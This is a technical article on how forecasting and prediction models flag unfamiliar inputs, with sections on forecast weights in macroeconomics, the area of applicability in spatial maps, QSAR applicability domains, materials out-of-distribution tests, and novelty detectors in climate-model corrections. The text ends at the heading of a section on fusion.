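A random forest's weights are never negative, so the lowest weight it can give quarter C is zero. If half the trees put the new quarter in a leaf with A alone and the other half put it in a leaf with A and B, the weights on A, B and C are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The forecast is then 1.25%.

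Boosted trees take more bookkeeping because each tree learns from the errors of earlier trees. A neural network for regression usually ends in a linear layer, which multiplies the previous layer's outputs by coefficients and adds them up. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use those outputs as the inputs of a ridge regression and apply the formula above. The result is approximate because training usually stops before the coefficients reach their optimum. They choose λ so that the regression's forecasts match the network's as closely as possible, and report an accuracy above 99%.

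### Four measures borrowed from finance

An investor's return is a weighted sum of the returns on different assets, much as these forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues therefore describe the weights with four measures from portfolio management:

- Concentration is the share of the total absolute weight that the largest 5% of weights hold, or Σ_top 5% |wᵢ| / Σ |wᵢ|. Equal weights give about 5%. A high value in an unprecedented quarter might mean that very few past quarters resemble it.
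- The short position is the sum of the negative weights, Σ min(wᵢ, 0). A large one means that the forecast relies on past events in reverse, so it may fail if booms and slumps do not mirror each other.
- Leverage is the sum of all weights, Σ wᵢ. A value above 1 means that the model amplifies past outcomes, which may be a sign of extrapolation.
- Turnover is Σⱼ Σᵢ |wⱼᵢ − wⱼ₋₁,ᵢ|, the total change in weights from each forecast j − 1 to the next. A jump might mean that conditions changed abruptly, or that the model's matches with the past are unstable.

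In the regression from the example with three quarters, the short position grows with distance from the data, but concentration does not. The short position is −0.67 for an input of −4 and about −100 for an input of −400. The largest weight's share of the total is 58% for an ordinary input of −1, 57% for −4 and 50% for −400.

Leverage is 1 for all of these inputs. If every past outcome were one point higher, the regression's intercept and forecast would also be one point higher, so the weights must add up to 1. According to the paper, leverage in linear models can differ from 1 for new inputs, but its tables show 1.00 for both linear models in every quarter listed. Leverage is therefore no more useful as a warning in these models than in a random forest.

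### 2020Q3 and the match with 2008

The seven models included ridge regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a standard neural network. They also included kernel ridge regression, which replaces x Xᵀ with a nonlinear measure of similarity, and a factor model, which condenses the dataset into four factors and adds recent values of inflation. The last was the Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN), which has a structure taken from economic theory, in which inflation depends on expectations, spare capacity and commodity prices.

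| Model | Concentration, 2020Q3 | Short position, 2020Q3 | Leverage, 2020Q3 | Concentration, 2021Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 51% | 0 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Boosted trees | 49% | 0 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Neural network | 35% | −0.13 | 3.18 | 19% |
| Kernel ridge | 22% | −2.42 | 0.99 | 19% |
| HNN | 18% | −2.41 | 0.43 | 13% |
| Ridge | 16% | −5.27 | 1.00 | 17% |
| Factor model | 16% | −18.78 | 1.00 | 18% |

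In forecasting inflation for 2020Q3, the machine-learning models put too much weight on the financial crisis of 2008–09, especially 2008Q4, when oil prices had also plunged. Inflation fell sharply then, but it did not fall as sharply after the pandemic began. The standard network gave a weight of over 0.2 to 2009Q1 and nearly 0.1 to 2001Q4, and its leverage of 3.18 amplified the error. The boosted trees also relied on a small number of quarters, but few of these had very negative inflation, so their error was smaller.

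Ridge regression and HNN also made the mistake described in the example. They gave negative weight to the late-1970s surge in inflation, as if early 2020 were its opposite, and this pushed their forecasts down further.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that an analyst could have removed these implausible contributions by hand, which would have brought both forecasts out of deflation and much closer to the actual figure. They don't give the corrected forecasts or a rule for the correction, and the result depends on the rule. In the example, deleting quarter C's contribution raises the forecast from −2% to 2%. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives 1.2%, and refitting the regression without C gives 0.8%. Implausible contributions are also easier to pick out once the outcome is known, although the researchers argue that the risk of comparing 2020 with 2008 was obvious to analysts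 at the time.

### Early 2021 and the match with the 2010s

Inflation in 2021Q1 was 4%. Ridge regression matched the quarter strongly to the 2010s and forecast close to 2%, the Federal Reserve's target. The paper's introduction says that the standard network and the boosted trees forecast slightly more than 2%, because they matched the quarter to the years before the pandemic. Its detailed results, however, say that they forecast about 3.6%, the average of the training data, with weights spread fairly evenly over history. Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel, in *Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies*, repeat the introduction's account for the boosted trees, which they say gave more weight to the last 30 years.

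In the first account, the models found a close match that turned out to be wrong. In the second, they found no match and fell back on the average, which matters for a warning system because an analyst could have recognised this as a sign that the forecast was uninformed. Concentration, the share of weight on the most heavily weighted 5% of quarters, is a poor way to tell the two accounts apart. It would be about 9% if a model spread its weight evenly over the last 30 years and about 5% if it did so over the whole sample, but the reported values for these two models are higher, at 18% and 19%.

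For ridge regression, at least, the inputs resembled earlier ones but led to a different outcome. The relationship between inputs and outcome may have changed. But kernel ridge regression used the same underlying dataset and gave extra weight to the years from 1974 to 1986, so the data did contain signs of high inflation, at least by a different measure of similarity. Ridge regression's short position was also still −4.88, almost as large as in 2020Q3, probably because its lagged inputs included the spring of 2020. It had shrunk to −1.68 by 2022Q2.

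Kernel ridge regression matched 2021Q1 with both inflation surges of the 1970s and forecast too much inflation. HNN gave weight to the second surge but also to the years after 2008, and its forecast was also high. For 2021Q2, HNN gave weight to both surges and correctly forecast 5%. The standard network gave them almost no weight and instead matched the quarter with periods of falling inflation, including the mid-1980s and 2009Q1. Its forecast was 7.5 points too low.

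Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that by mid-2021 these weights gave an analyst quantitative support for expecting high inflation. But the analyst would also have seen another network forecast a sharp fall, with its own list of historical matches. The weights show why the forecasts differ, though the analyst still has to decide which match is better.

By the time inflation peaked in 2022Q2, all the models discussed in detail except ridge regression gave high weight to the 1970s. This was less impressive because inflation had already been high for a year and the models use recent inflation as an input.

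The models that matched 2021Q1 to the 1970s were only slightly more accurate over the whole period from 2021Q1 to 2024Q1. HNN's typical error (root mean squared error) was 10% smaller than that of the benchmark, a regression on the last four quarters of the variable being forecast. Kernel ridge regression's error was 3% smaller than the benchmark's, and that of the boosted trees, which did not make this match, was 1% smaller. When 2020 is included, the boosted trees were the most accurate, with an error 20% below the benchmark's, while HNN's was 36% above it.

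### A forecast contraction in 2025

The forecasts for 2025 are a better test, because the researchers published them before the outcome was known. In a version of the paper dated December 2024, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2024) reported that the neural network and the random forest, using data up to 2024Q1, predicted a mild contraction in 2025Q1. The forecasts put heavy weight on the financial crisis and on the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s.

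US output did shrink in 2025Q1, at an annual rate of roughly half a percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The decline was largely due to companies stocking up on imports, which the accounts subtract, before new tariffs. Output grew again in the second quarter, at an annual rate of more than 3%. The two models had the right sign, but the contraction had little in common with the financial crisis or the early 1980s. A forecast made with data from a year earlier could hardly have accounted for the tariffs.

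The recession forecasts were worse. A random forest trained to predict recessions directly put the probability of one in May 2025 at 70 to 75% (the paper gives both figures), while a neural network put it at 33%. Growth that quarter makes it very unlikely that May was a recession month. For May 2024, the forest's probability was above 50% and kernel ridge regression's was above 90%, but there was no recession then. Most of the models had also forecast zero or negative growth for early 2023. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues acknowledge that those 2023 forecasts were far off, and attribute the worst errors to too much weight on the financial crisis and on past periods of rapid interest-rate rises.

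### Whether concentration works as an alarm

An alarm based on high concentration would have missed the large errors of ridge regression and HNN in 2020Q3. The paper describes those errors as massive, but the two models' concentration was only 16% and 18%, while it was unusually high for the random forest and the boosted trees. The short position doesn't separate good forecasts from bad any better. It was almost identical for HNN and kernel ridge regression, yet kernel ridge regression's forecast stayed modestly positive.

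Concentrated forecasts can also be very accurate. In 2020Q2, the boosted trees correctly forecast a fall in inflation by putting most of their weight on 2008Q4, 2009Q1 and 2015Q1. Relying on the financial crisis then failed in 2020Q3. High concentration shows that a forecast has few precedents, but it can occur both when a rare event repeats and when an event has no precedent.

The Great Recession of 2007–09 provides more counterexamples. The researchers trained the models on data up to early 2007. Unemployment rose fastest in 2009Q1. The boosted trees' forecast for that quarter made one quarter ahead had a concentration of 63% and captured much of the rise, while their forecast made four quarters ahead had a concentration of 10% and predicted almost no change. An alarm triggered by high concentration would therefore have flagged only the more accurate forecast.

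High leverage and a large short position also accompanied good forecasts in that quarter. The standard network was the most accurate model one quarter ahead, with a leverage of 2.06, and the factor model came second, with a short position of −8.28. For output growth over the whole recession, both models' errors were 37% below the benchmark's. The network gave weight to every major recession in its training data and amplified them, much as it did in 2020Q3, but this time past recessions were the right comparison.

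The researchers propose the measures mainly to help people interpret forecasts, and the episodes suit that purpose. To validate the measures as an alarm, they would need to compute each one for every quarter, set the threshold in advance, and count both missed failures and false alarms. The paper's tables give concentration for only three of the 17 quarters in the inflation test, and all 17 come from one pandemic and its aftermath. *LGB+* (2026) applies similar weights to a few more hand-picked forecasts, including one of the gap between long- and short-term interest rates at the end of 2024 (0.72 predicted, 0.93 actual). The March 2026 slides list confidence bands for the weights as future work, so there is no standard way yet to tell whether a high weight on 2008Q4 is stable or partly due to chance.

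### Earlier forecasting by similarity

Other economists use similarity to make the forecast itself. In *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020) choose a trigger variable, such as the change in unemployment over the past quarter. They give more weight to past months whose trigger value is closer to the current one, then use those weights to fit an autoregression, a model that predicts a variable from its own past values. If the weights decrease only very slowly as the difference grows, the result is almost the same as an ordinary autoregression.

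The test used 14 monthly US series from 1980 to 2017. A similarity method had the lowest error for 10 of them, but the gains were small. For employment, an ordinary autoregression with more lags did equally well. The comparison also favours similarity methods, because for each series it sets the best of about 40 similarity-based versions against about 10 alternatives.

Marcellino and colleagues report larger gains in recessions, especially for employment, unemployment and industrial production, but the best similarity forecasts differed significantly from the simplest autoregression for only 1 of the 14 series. The number rose to 9 when the models also used their own recent errors, though using recent errors improves ordinary autoregressions in recessions too. The results pool every recession since 1980, so they do not show how the method did in the Great Recession alone. An earlier method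 by Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong corrects a forecast using the errors made in similar past periods, and Marcellino and colleagues describe its performance in recessions as fairly good.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that such adjustments would do little to improve a flexible model's forecast, because the forecast already depends on how similar the current quarter is to past ones.

The total weight that the method of Marcellino and colleagues gives to past months could serve as an unfamiliarity score, but the fitting step discards it. Suppose two past months have trigger values of 1 and 2, and a month at distance d from the current value gets a weight of exp(−d²/2). If the current value is 2, the weights are 0.61 and 1, which add up to 1.61. If it is 5, they are 0.0003 and 0.011, which add up to about 0.011. The much lower total shows that neither month is a close match, but the fitted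 coefficients depend only on the ratio of the weights, so the nearer month still gets 97% of the influence.

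## Maps and molecules: where a model may be applied

Map-makers and chemists often turn an unfamiliarity score into a boundary and trust a model's predictions only inside it. Maps need this boundary because a model trained on a few hundred field sites may have to predict values for millions of other locations. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) mentions a global map of soil nematodes that shows values for central Africa and north-east Asia, although no training data came from either region. Global maps often leave out Antarctica because experts know it is different, but an unusual combination of rainfall and temperature on an ordinary-looking hillside is much harder to notice.

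### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma compare locations by their predictors, which are the variables the model uses, such as rainfall and summer temperature. Distance in kilometres plays no part, so a site on another continent can be familiar. The calculation has four steps:

1. Standardise each predictor with the mean and standard deviation of the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
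3. Find the distance from the new location to the nearest training case.
4. Divide this by the average distance between all pairs of training cases.

The dissimilarity index (DI) is the distance in predictor space from a location to its nearest training case, divided by the average distance between training cases. In the paper's illustration, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, so the DI is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07. A DI of 0 means that some training case has exactly the same predictor values as the location.

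A predictor's importance is the rise in the forest's error when that predictor's values are randomly shuffled. In one case study, importances ranged from 1.5 to 12, so a difference of one standard deviation in the most important predictor counted as much as a difference of eight standard deviations in the least important. The DI shrinks the influence of weak variables, while outPro drops them.

Like outPro's distance, the DI depends on the size of the gaps between values. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm changes those gaps but not the order of the sites. The forest's predictions therefore stay the same, but Meyer and Pebesma warn that the transformation can strongly affect the boundary.

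Suppose rainfall is the only predictor and the training sites have 100, 200 and 400 mm. A new site with 800 mm is 400 mm from the nearest training site, and the average distance between training sites is 200 mm. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a dissimilarity index (DI) of 2. On a logarithmic scale where each doubling is one unit, the nearest site is 1 unit away and the average distance is 4/3, so the DI is 0.75. Because the DI depends on the scale, someone has to decide which scale better reflects how rainfall affects the outcome.

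### How cross-validation sets the boundary

Meyer and Pebesma define the area of applicability as the region where, on average, the model's cross-validation error applies. Cross-validation divides the training cases into groups called folds, holds out each fold in turn, trains on the others and measures the error on the held-out cases. It therefore measures errors only at certain distances from the training data. To find those distances, the method computes each training case's DI from the nearest case in a different fold. A new location is inside the area if its DI is no higher than the 95th percentile of these values.

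Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, gives the cutoff as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which differs from the version of the method published in 2021. This cutoff excludes about 0.35% of training cases if their DI values follow a normal distribution, but 4.8% if they follow an exponential one. Two maps that both show an area of applicability may therefore use noticeably different rules.

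The choice of folds matters even more. Field sites are often clustered, since a team that reaches a remote valley usually takes several samples there. With random folds, almost every held-out site has a close neighbour from its own cluster in the training data, so the distances and the threshold are tiny. If whole clusters are held out instead, the model has to predict each one from the others, which raises the measured error and the threshold.

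Meyer and Pebesma showed this on a simulated map of Europe with 500 training sites in 50 clusters:

| Folds | Cross-validation error | Area of applicability | True error inside the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | smaller | 0.024 |
| Whole clusters | 0.039 | considerably larger | 0.043 |

Both boundaries meet the definition, because the true error inside each is close to its cross-validation error. The boundary that encloses the larger area also has the larger error. A prediction inside the area can still be poor, but the reported error is a fair guide to its accuracy. A map therefore has to show the boundary together with its error. Meyer and Pebesma prefer to hold out whole clusters here, because random folds mostly measure how well the model reproduces variation within a cluster.

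*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method, which chooses folds so that the geographical distance from held-out sites to training sites is about the same as from the map's other locations to training sites. It was tested on a random forest model that predicts the number of plant species across South America from clustered survey plots. The typical error was 24.2 with random folds and 33.3, or 38% higher, with matched folds, while the variation explained fell from 71% to 47%.

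Matched folds can also lead to a different choice of model. Cutting the predictors from 11 to 5 lowered the error under matched folds to 32.0 but raised it slightly under random folds, from 24.2 to 24.3, so a researcher who used random folds would have had no reason to cut them.

### Evidence from simulated maps

Testing the boundary requires true outcomes everywhere on the map, which field data cannot provide. Meyer and Pebesma therefore simulated an outcome for all of Europe from six climate variables. They used 81 versions of the formula, sampled 25, 50, 75 or 100 random sites, and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 972 prediction tasks. For each task, they trained a random forest on 19 climate variables and tried six percentiles of the training DI as the threshold. At the 95th percentile, the average gap between the true error inside the area and the cross-validation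 error was 0.002. Outcomes ran from 0 to 1 in the example they describe. Outside the area, the true error was much higher.

They examined one of these maps in detail, with 50 training sites and a threshold of 0.59. The typical error was 0.07 inside the area, 0.38 outside it and 0.10 over the whole map, while cross-validation had given 0.08. These rounded figures imply that about 4% of the map lay outside the area and contributed roughly half of the total squared error. The places least like the training data included the Alps and the west coast of Norway.

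The DI correlated with the size of the error on this map at 0.71, compared with 0.62 when all predictors had equal weight. The spread of the trees' predictions, which map-makers commonly use as a measure of uncertainty, had a different spatial pattern from the errors. This fits the earlier finding that trees can make similar predictions far outside the training data.

Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that their simulations favour the method because each outcome was an exact function of climate, so a model could go wrong almost only where it lacked training data. In real surveys, soil, land use and measurement error also affect the outcome, so the DI would be a weaker guide to the error. They also chose the 95th percentile from the same 972 tasks on which they report its success, and all of those tasks used random forests and randomly placed sites. The error inside the boundary agreed with the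 cross-validation error on average over many maps, but the two can still differ for any single map.

### When only one training case is nearby

Like any nearest-neighbour distance, the DI can depend on a single stray training case. A location with a DI of 0.3 is inside a boundary at 0.59 whether its nearest training case is alone or has 40 others around it. If a lone survey plot was mismeasured or unusual for its climate, there are no nearby data to correct for it.

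Cross-validation gives little support for trusting the model near an isolated plot. With that plot held out, the nearest remaining case is far away, so the plot's dissimilarity index is likely to be above the threshold, which puts it outside the area where the model may be applied. But once the plot is back in the training data, everything close to it counts as inside.

CAST, a free package for the statistical language R, addresses this with local point density, the number of training cases within the threshold distance of each location. In the example, one location has a density of 1 and the other has at least 41, although both have a DI of 0.3. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a way to assess uncertainty in spatial predictions, and R-bloggers' *Rethinking Validation for Spatial Machine Learning* (2026) recommends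 using it together with the area of applicability. The density does not change the area's boundary, so a map-maker has to publish it as a second layer or set a minimum count.

Besides setting a threshold, CAST can estimate how error grows as cases become less like the training data. It repeats cross-validation many times, with folds that range from three large clusters in predictor space down to single cases. Holding out a large cluster tests the model on cases far from the remaining data, while holding out a single case usually tests it on one nearby. CAST then fits a curve relating error to the DI and uses it to map the expected error at each location. Because this procedure measures errors at greater distances, it usually raises the threshold too.

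This partly settles whether to use 1 + u or 1 + u² to widen an interval. The errors on deliberately distant cases show which curve fits better, at least over the distances the folds create. Beyond those distances the curve is again a guess, and Meyer and colleagues advise against using it outside the area of applicability.

### Similarity between molecules

Chemists faced this problem before map-makers did. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The model's applicability domain is the range of molecules for which its predictions are considered reliable. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets standards for chemical testing, includes a defined applicability domain in its principles for validating QSAR models, but there is no single accepted way to calculate one.

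A common way to compare molecules is to list their structural features, such as particular rings or groups of atoms. This list is called a fingerprint. The Tanimoto similarity of molecules A and B is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in either:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If A has 8 features, B has 10 and they share 6, the similarity is 6 / (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5. The similarity also depends on the molecules' sizes. A small molecule whose 8 features all occur in a larger molecule with 32 has a similarity to it of only 8/32, or 0.25, even though none of its features are new.

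*A Comparison of Nine Machine Learning Mutagenicity Models* describes a program that predicts whether a compound causes mutations, using training molecules with a similarity to it of at least 0.5. If the program can't make a prediction from these, it tries again with a cutoff of 0.2 and warns that the compound may be outside the domain. Raising the cutoffs makes predictions more accurate but leaves more compounds without a prediction. The developers chose both values as defaults, so neither has a stated error rate.

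Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tested whether similarity predicts error. They compared several measures using cross-validation on 20 in-house sets of molecular activity data. The two useful measures were the similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity. Predictions were most accurate for molecules with a close match or many neighbours, whichever QSAR method or molecular description they used. These two measures closely resemble the DI and local point density, which map-makers developed much later.

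The pattern was weaker for many training sets of diverse molecules. Among those sets, it appeared stronger where similar structures tended to have similar activity. Using similarity as a warning generally depends on this relationship. If replacing one atom can eliminate a drug's effect, a close match in the training data offers little reassurance.

### Similarity against the classifier's own probability

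A classifier also produces a class probability, such as a 70% chance that a compound is toxic. A probability near 50% means that the compound is close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) compared class probabilities and other confidence measures, such as the spread of predictions within an ensemble, with seven novelty measures. The novelty measures scored how unlike the training data a molecule was, for example by its average distance to the five nearest training molecules. The comparison covered six kinds of classifier, including random forests and neural networks, on ten chemical datasets.

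No novelty measure beat a confidence measure on any dataset with any classifier, though a few tied after rounding. For random forests, the class probability ranked predictions by reliability significantly better than chance on all ten datasets, while the novelty measures did so on zero to five, depending on the measure.

These comparisons use an AUROC that needs careful reading. The researchers ranked molecules from the most reliable prediction of one class to the most reliable prediction of the other, with the doubtful cases in the middle. A useless reliability measure still gets credit for the classifier's own accuracy, so its expected AUROC is not 0.5 but

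AUROC for random order = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of each class that the classifier gets right. A measure that perfectly separated right from wrong predictions would reach 1 − (1 − sensitivity)(1 − specificity).

On a dataset of 6,512 compounds tested for mutagenicity, the random forest had a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.770. Ordering the compounds at random within each predicted class would therefore give an area under the ROC curve of 0.797, and a perfect order would give 0.959. Ordering them by class probability gave 0.87. The novelty measures gave 0.78 to 0.81, so they were about as useful as rejecting compounds at random. When class probability was used to rank the predictions, the most certain 30% had an error rate below 10%, and errors rose sharply in the least certain 10 to 20%.

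Klingspohn and colleagues explain the result by where unusual molecules lie relative to the decision boundary. Some are close to it, where there are too few training cases to place the boundary accurately. Others are extreme examples of their class, far from the boundary and easy to classify. A novelty measure flags both kinds because it ignores class labels. The researchers add that distances are hard to measure well in data with many variables, and some of their datasets had more than 150.

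The confidence measures helped most on problems of medium difficulty and made little difference when the classifier was already very good or very bad. On one dataset where the forest got about 95% of each class right, ranking the predictions at random scored 0.954 and ranking them perfectly scored 0.998, so there was almost no room for improvement. On a dataset about liver effects, every measure scored between 0.54 and 0.59 with the forest. A classifier that cannot separate the classes also gives no indication of which of its predictions are doubtful.

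### When each signal wins

The results for maps and molecules seem to conflict because the two tests contain different kinds of error. In the simulated maps, the outcome was an exact function of the predictors, so most errors came from gaps in the training data, and distance detected them well. In the chemical datasets, the classes overlapped and some labels were noisy. Klingspohn and colleagues also split nine of the ten datasets at random, so most test molecules in those nine probably had similar ones in the training data. Most errors therefore came from ambiguous cases in regions the training data covered, which class probabilities identify well.

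The study is therefore strong evidence for using class probabilities on molecules like those in the training set, but it provides little evidence about molecules from a new chemical family. For those, a model can give the wrong class a high probability. Suppose training molecules have up to eight rings, and all those with more than five are toxic. A forest treats a molecule with 50 rings like one with eight, so it gives a probability of toxicity near 100%.

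*Machine Learning Modeling for ABC Transporter Efflux and Inhibition* uses only the class probability, counting any compound with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6 as out of domain. This rule removes ambiguous compounds but would accept the molecule with 50 rings. The researchers also excluded the rejected compounds when they evaluated the model, so its accuracy has to be read together with the share of compounds that received a prediction.

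Class probabilities are an especially poor check when a program has searched for molecules that maximise them. *PROFIS* describes such a method for designing possible drugs. The search looks for molecules that a classifier rates as active with high confidence, so its candidates tend to have high probabilities even when those probabilities are wrong. The researchers therefore define the applicability domain by distance, using a candidate's average similarity to the three nearest training molecules.

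Models that predict a number have no class probability, so chemists often use the spread of an ensemble, as physicists do, or train a model to predict its own variance. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) takes the second approach with a model that predicts how strongly molecules bind to certain radioactive metals. The largest errors mostly fell outside a domain set by the predicted variance. But on a chemically diverse set of compounds, only a little over 60% of predictions stayed within the range of errors seen during training.

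Since the two signals help detect different errors, a model can use both. *Explainable random forest predictions of polyester biodegradability using high-throughput biodegradation data* follows a framework with separate tests for validity, reliability and decidability. The validity test checks whether the input resembles anything in the training data. A plastic passes if each of its structural features appears in at least one training sample and it has every feature that all the training samples share. This is a range check for features that are either present or absent. The researchers chose it partly because a stricter test would reject too many valid samples when the dataset is small.

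*Odor-Sight* uses a neural network to predict the activity of odour molecules and measures how unfamiliar each atom's surroundings are. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, it accepted 380 of 420 held-out compounds. The error rate was 9.2% for the accepted compounds and 15% for the 40 it rejected. The result at this single threshold is weak evidence that the method detects errors, because the rejected group contained only 6 errors and 40 compounds picked at random would contain about 4. The continuous score provides better evidence, with an AUROC of 0.738 for finding misclassified compounds.

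Fingerprint similarity and the familiarity of single atoms can also conflict. The cancer drug imatinib as a whole is unlike the training molecules, but *Odor-Sight* places it inside the domain because each atom has familiar surroundings. The method also accepted four of six compounds that the researchers considered structurally distant. Accepting such molecules is reasonable if the activity depends mainly on small parts of the molecule, but if it depends on the whole structure, the familiar parts may form a combination that the training data did not cover.

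### Unfamiliar in name only

Researchers often test a model on unfamiliar materials by leaving a category out of its training data, such as every compound that contains iron. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) examined more than 700 such tests and found that most of the left-out materials still lay in regions that the training data covered well.

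They used three large databases of calculated material properties. Each test left out the materials with a particular element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. The models, which ranged from random forests to a language model, mainly predicted formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a material forms from its elements. The measure of accuracy was

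R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean outcome),

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse.

In tests that each left out one element from the Materials Project database, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of cases, and boosted trees did in 68%. Tests that left out a crystal symmetry were easier still, and ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 for every space group, the finest of the symmetry categories. This is partly because crystals from different categories can be almost identical. Stretching a cubic crystal slightly makes it tetragonal, so removing all cubic crystals still leaves very similar ones in the training data.

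Much of a model's success with elements missing from its training data comes from how it represents them. Many of these models describe each element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and its electronegativity, a measure of how strongly it attracts electrons. Iron then lies between manganese and cobalt, so predicting the properties of its compounds is interpolation. In a small test with about 1,200 structures made from the six elements from chromium to copper, boosted trees had an R² of 0.93 when the researchers left out iron, the same as on a random split. The lowest R² was 0.87, when they left out copper, which is at the end of that range.

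A model that gives each element its own yes-or-no variable cannot interpolate like this, because its variable for iron never varies in the training data. The language model in the study did well on random splits but was usually the worst at predicting compounds of a missing element. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked information about which elements are similar, because it receives each element as text.

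The difficult cases were mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. In the tests with poor results, most left-out materials lay outside the region the training data covered. Adding training data or training for longer hardly helped in these cases, and sometimes made predictions worse. Random forests were the best or second-best model for all three elements, despite being among the weakest on random splits.

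A model with a low R² can still rank compounds usefully. If the true energies are −3, −2 and −1 and the predictions are −2, −1 and 0, every error is +1 and R² is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5, but the order is correct. ALIGNN's predictions for hydrogen compounds were too high in this way and had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values. For oxygen compounds, the correlation was 0.9. A simple correction could remove much of the error, but estimating it would require the true energies of a few compounds.

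An R² of 0.95 is still a large drop for ALIGNN, which reached 0.996 on random splits, because the unexplained share of the variation rises from 0.4% to 5%. If the outcomes vary equally in both test sets, the typical error is about 3.5 times as large. By Meyer and Pebesma's definition, such a test set would be outside the area of applicability, because the error from cross-validation no longer applies. Whether this result counts as good generalisation therefore depends on whether the user needs the model's usual accuracy or only a useful prediction.

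These results also affect how to test an unfamiliarity score. If a benchmark labels every iron compound as OOD because the training data contained no iron, it penalises a score that correctly rates those compounds as familiar.

### Measuring the density of training materials

Materials scientists often estimate the density of training data around a new material instead of relying on categories. In kernel density estimation, each training case contributes an amount that shrinks with its distance d from the new case, for example exp(−d² / 2h²), where h sets how quickly it shrinks. With h = 0.3, one neighbour at a distance of 0.3 contributes 0.61, and 40 such neighbours contribute 24. The sum therefore combines the closeness and number of neighbours, which the DI and local point density measure separately. Like the variance of a Gaussian process, the sum levels off far from the data, so it hardly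 distinguishes a distant material from an extremely distant one.

The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports that a density measure of this kind correlates with the errors of models that predict forces and energies between atoms. The measure also agrees well with how much models trained on different parts of the data differ in their predictions. *A Simple and Scalable Kernel Density Approach for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reduces the computation by using only the nearest neighbours and compressing the description of each atom's surroundings.

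A recent search for materials with extreme work functions used a density method by Schultz and colleagues that relates distance from the training data to measured error (*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, 2026). The work function is the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. Because extreme values are rare, the candidates of most interest are also likely to have the fewest close matches in the training data. In this study, the boundary of where the model may be applied lies where the typical error reaches about half the standard deviation of the outcome.

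Unlike a threshold at the 95th percentile, this one sets how large an error the user will accept, but it requires known outcomes at many distances from the data. The researchers also checked that most of their training materials fall inside the boundary. This tests for false alarms, but it doesn't show whether predictions are worse for candidates outside the boundary.

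## Climate, fusion and supercomputer models that reject unfamiliar states

A model can help to create the unfamiliar inputs it later receives, as can happen in a climate model with a learned correction. Conventional climate models calculate wind, temperature and humidity on a coarse grid and approximate anything smaller, such as individual clouds, which causes systematic errors. A neural network can learn from a more detailed simulation to correct these errors, and the climate model adds its correction at every time step. The corrected state becomes the network's next input, so a small mistake can push the simulated atmosphere slightly outside the training data, where the next correction is likely to be worse.

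Tests on held-out cases do not reveal this problem, because the detailed simulation produced those cases without any influence from the network.

### Switching off a correction column by column

Suppose the true temperature of a column, the stack of air above one grid cell, is steady at 10 °C. At each step, the conventional physics moves the column a tenth of the way towards 12 °C and the learned correction subtracts 0.2 degrees, so the two cancel at 10 °C. The training data cover temperatures from 8 to 12 °C, so training does not determine the correction below 8 °C.

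A disturbance now cools the column to 7 °C. If the network subtracts 1 °C there while the physics adds 0.5 °C, the column cools to 6.5 °C and keeps cooling towards 2 °C, where the two balance. A second network, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, might still subtract only 0.2 °C below 8 °C, and the column would then recover to 10 °C. Both networks can have identical errors on every held-out case. It therefore makes sense to test a learned correction with several random seeds and compare the full climate runs.

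A novelty detector computes an unfamiliarity score for each column and sets the correction to zero where the score is too high. With the correction off, the physics alone warms the example column from 7 to 7.5, 7.95 and then 8.36 °C, where the correction resumes. The result is now the same for both networks, because the detector discards their outputs where they differ. Other columns keep their corrections throughout.

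The fallback brings back part of the error the correction was meant to remove. Without the correction, the column settles at 12 °C, which is 2 degrees too warm. If the detector wrongly rejects the column on 20% of steps, the average correction shrinks to 0.16 degrees and the column settles at about 10.4 °C. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores and 10,000 columns across the globe, the detector would wrongly reject about 500 familiar columns at every step. If it rejects well over 5% of columns, that is a sign that the whole run is drifting away from its training data.

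The fallback must also be able to return the column to familiar states. Suppose the physics moves the column towards 13 °C instead, and the correction subtracts 0.3 degrees to keep it at 10 °C. If a disturbance warms the column to 12.5 °C, the detector switches the correction off, the physics takes the column to 13 °C, and the correction never resumes. One remedy is to include states from uncorrected runs in the training data.

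### A fusion model trained on two machines

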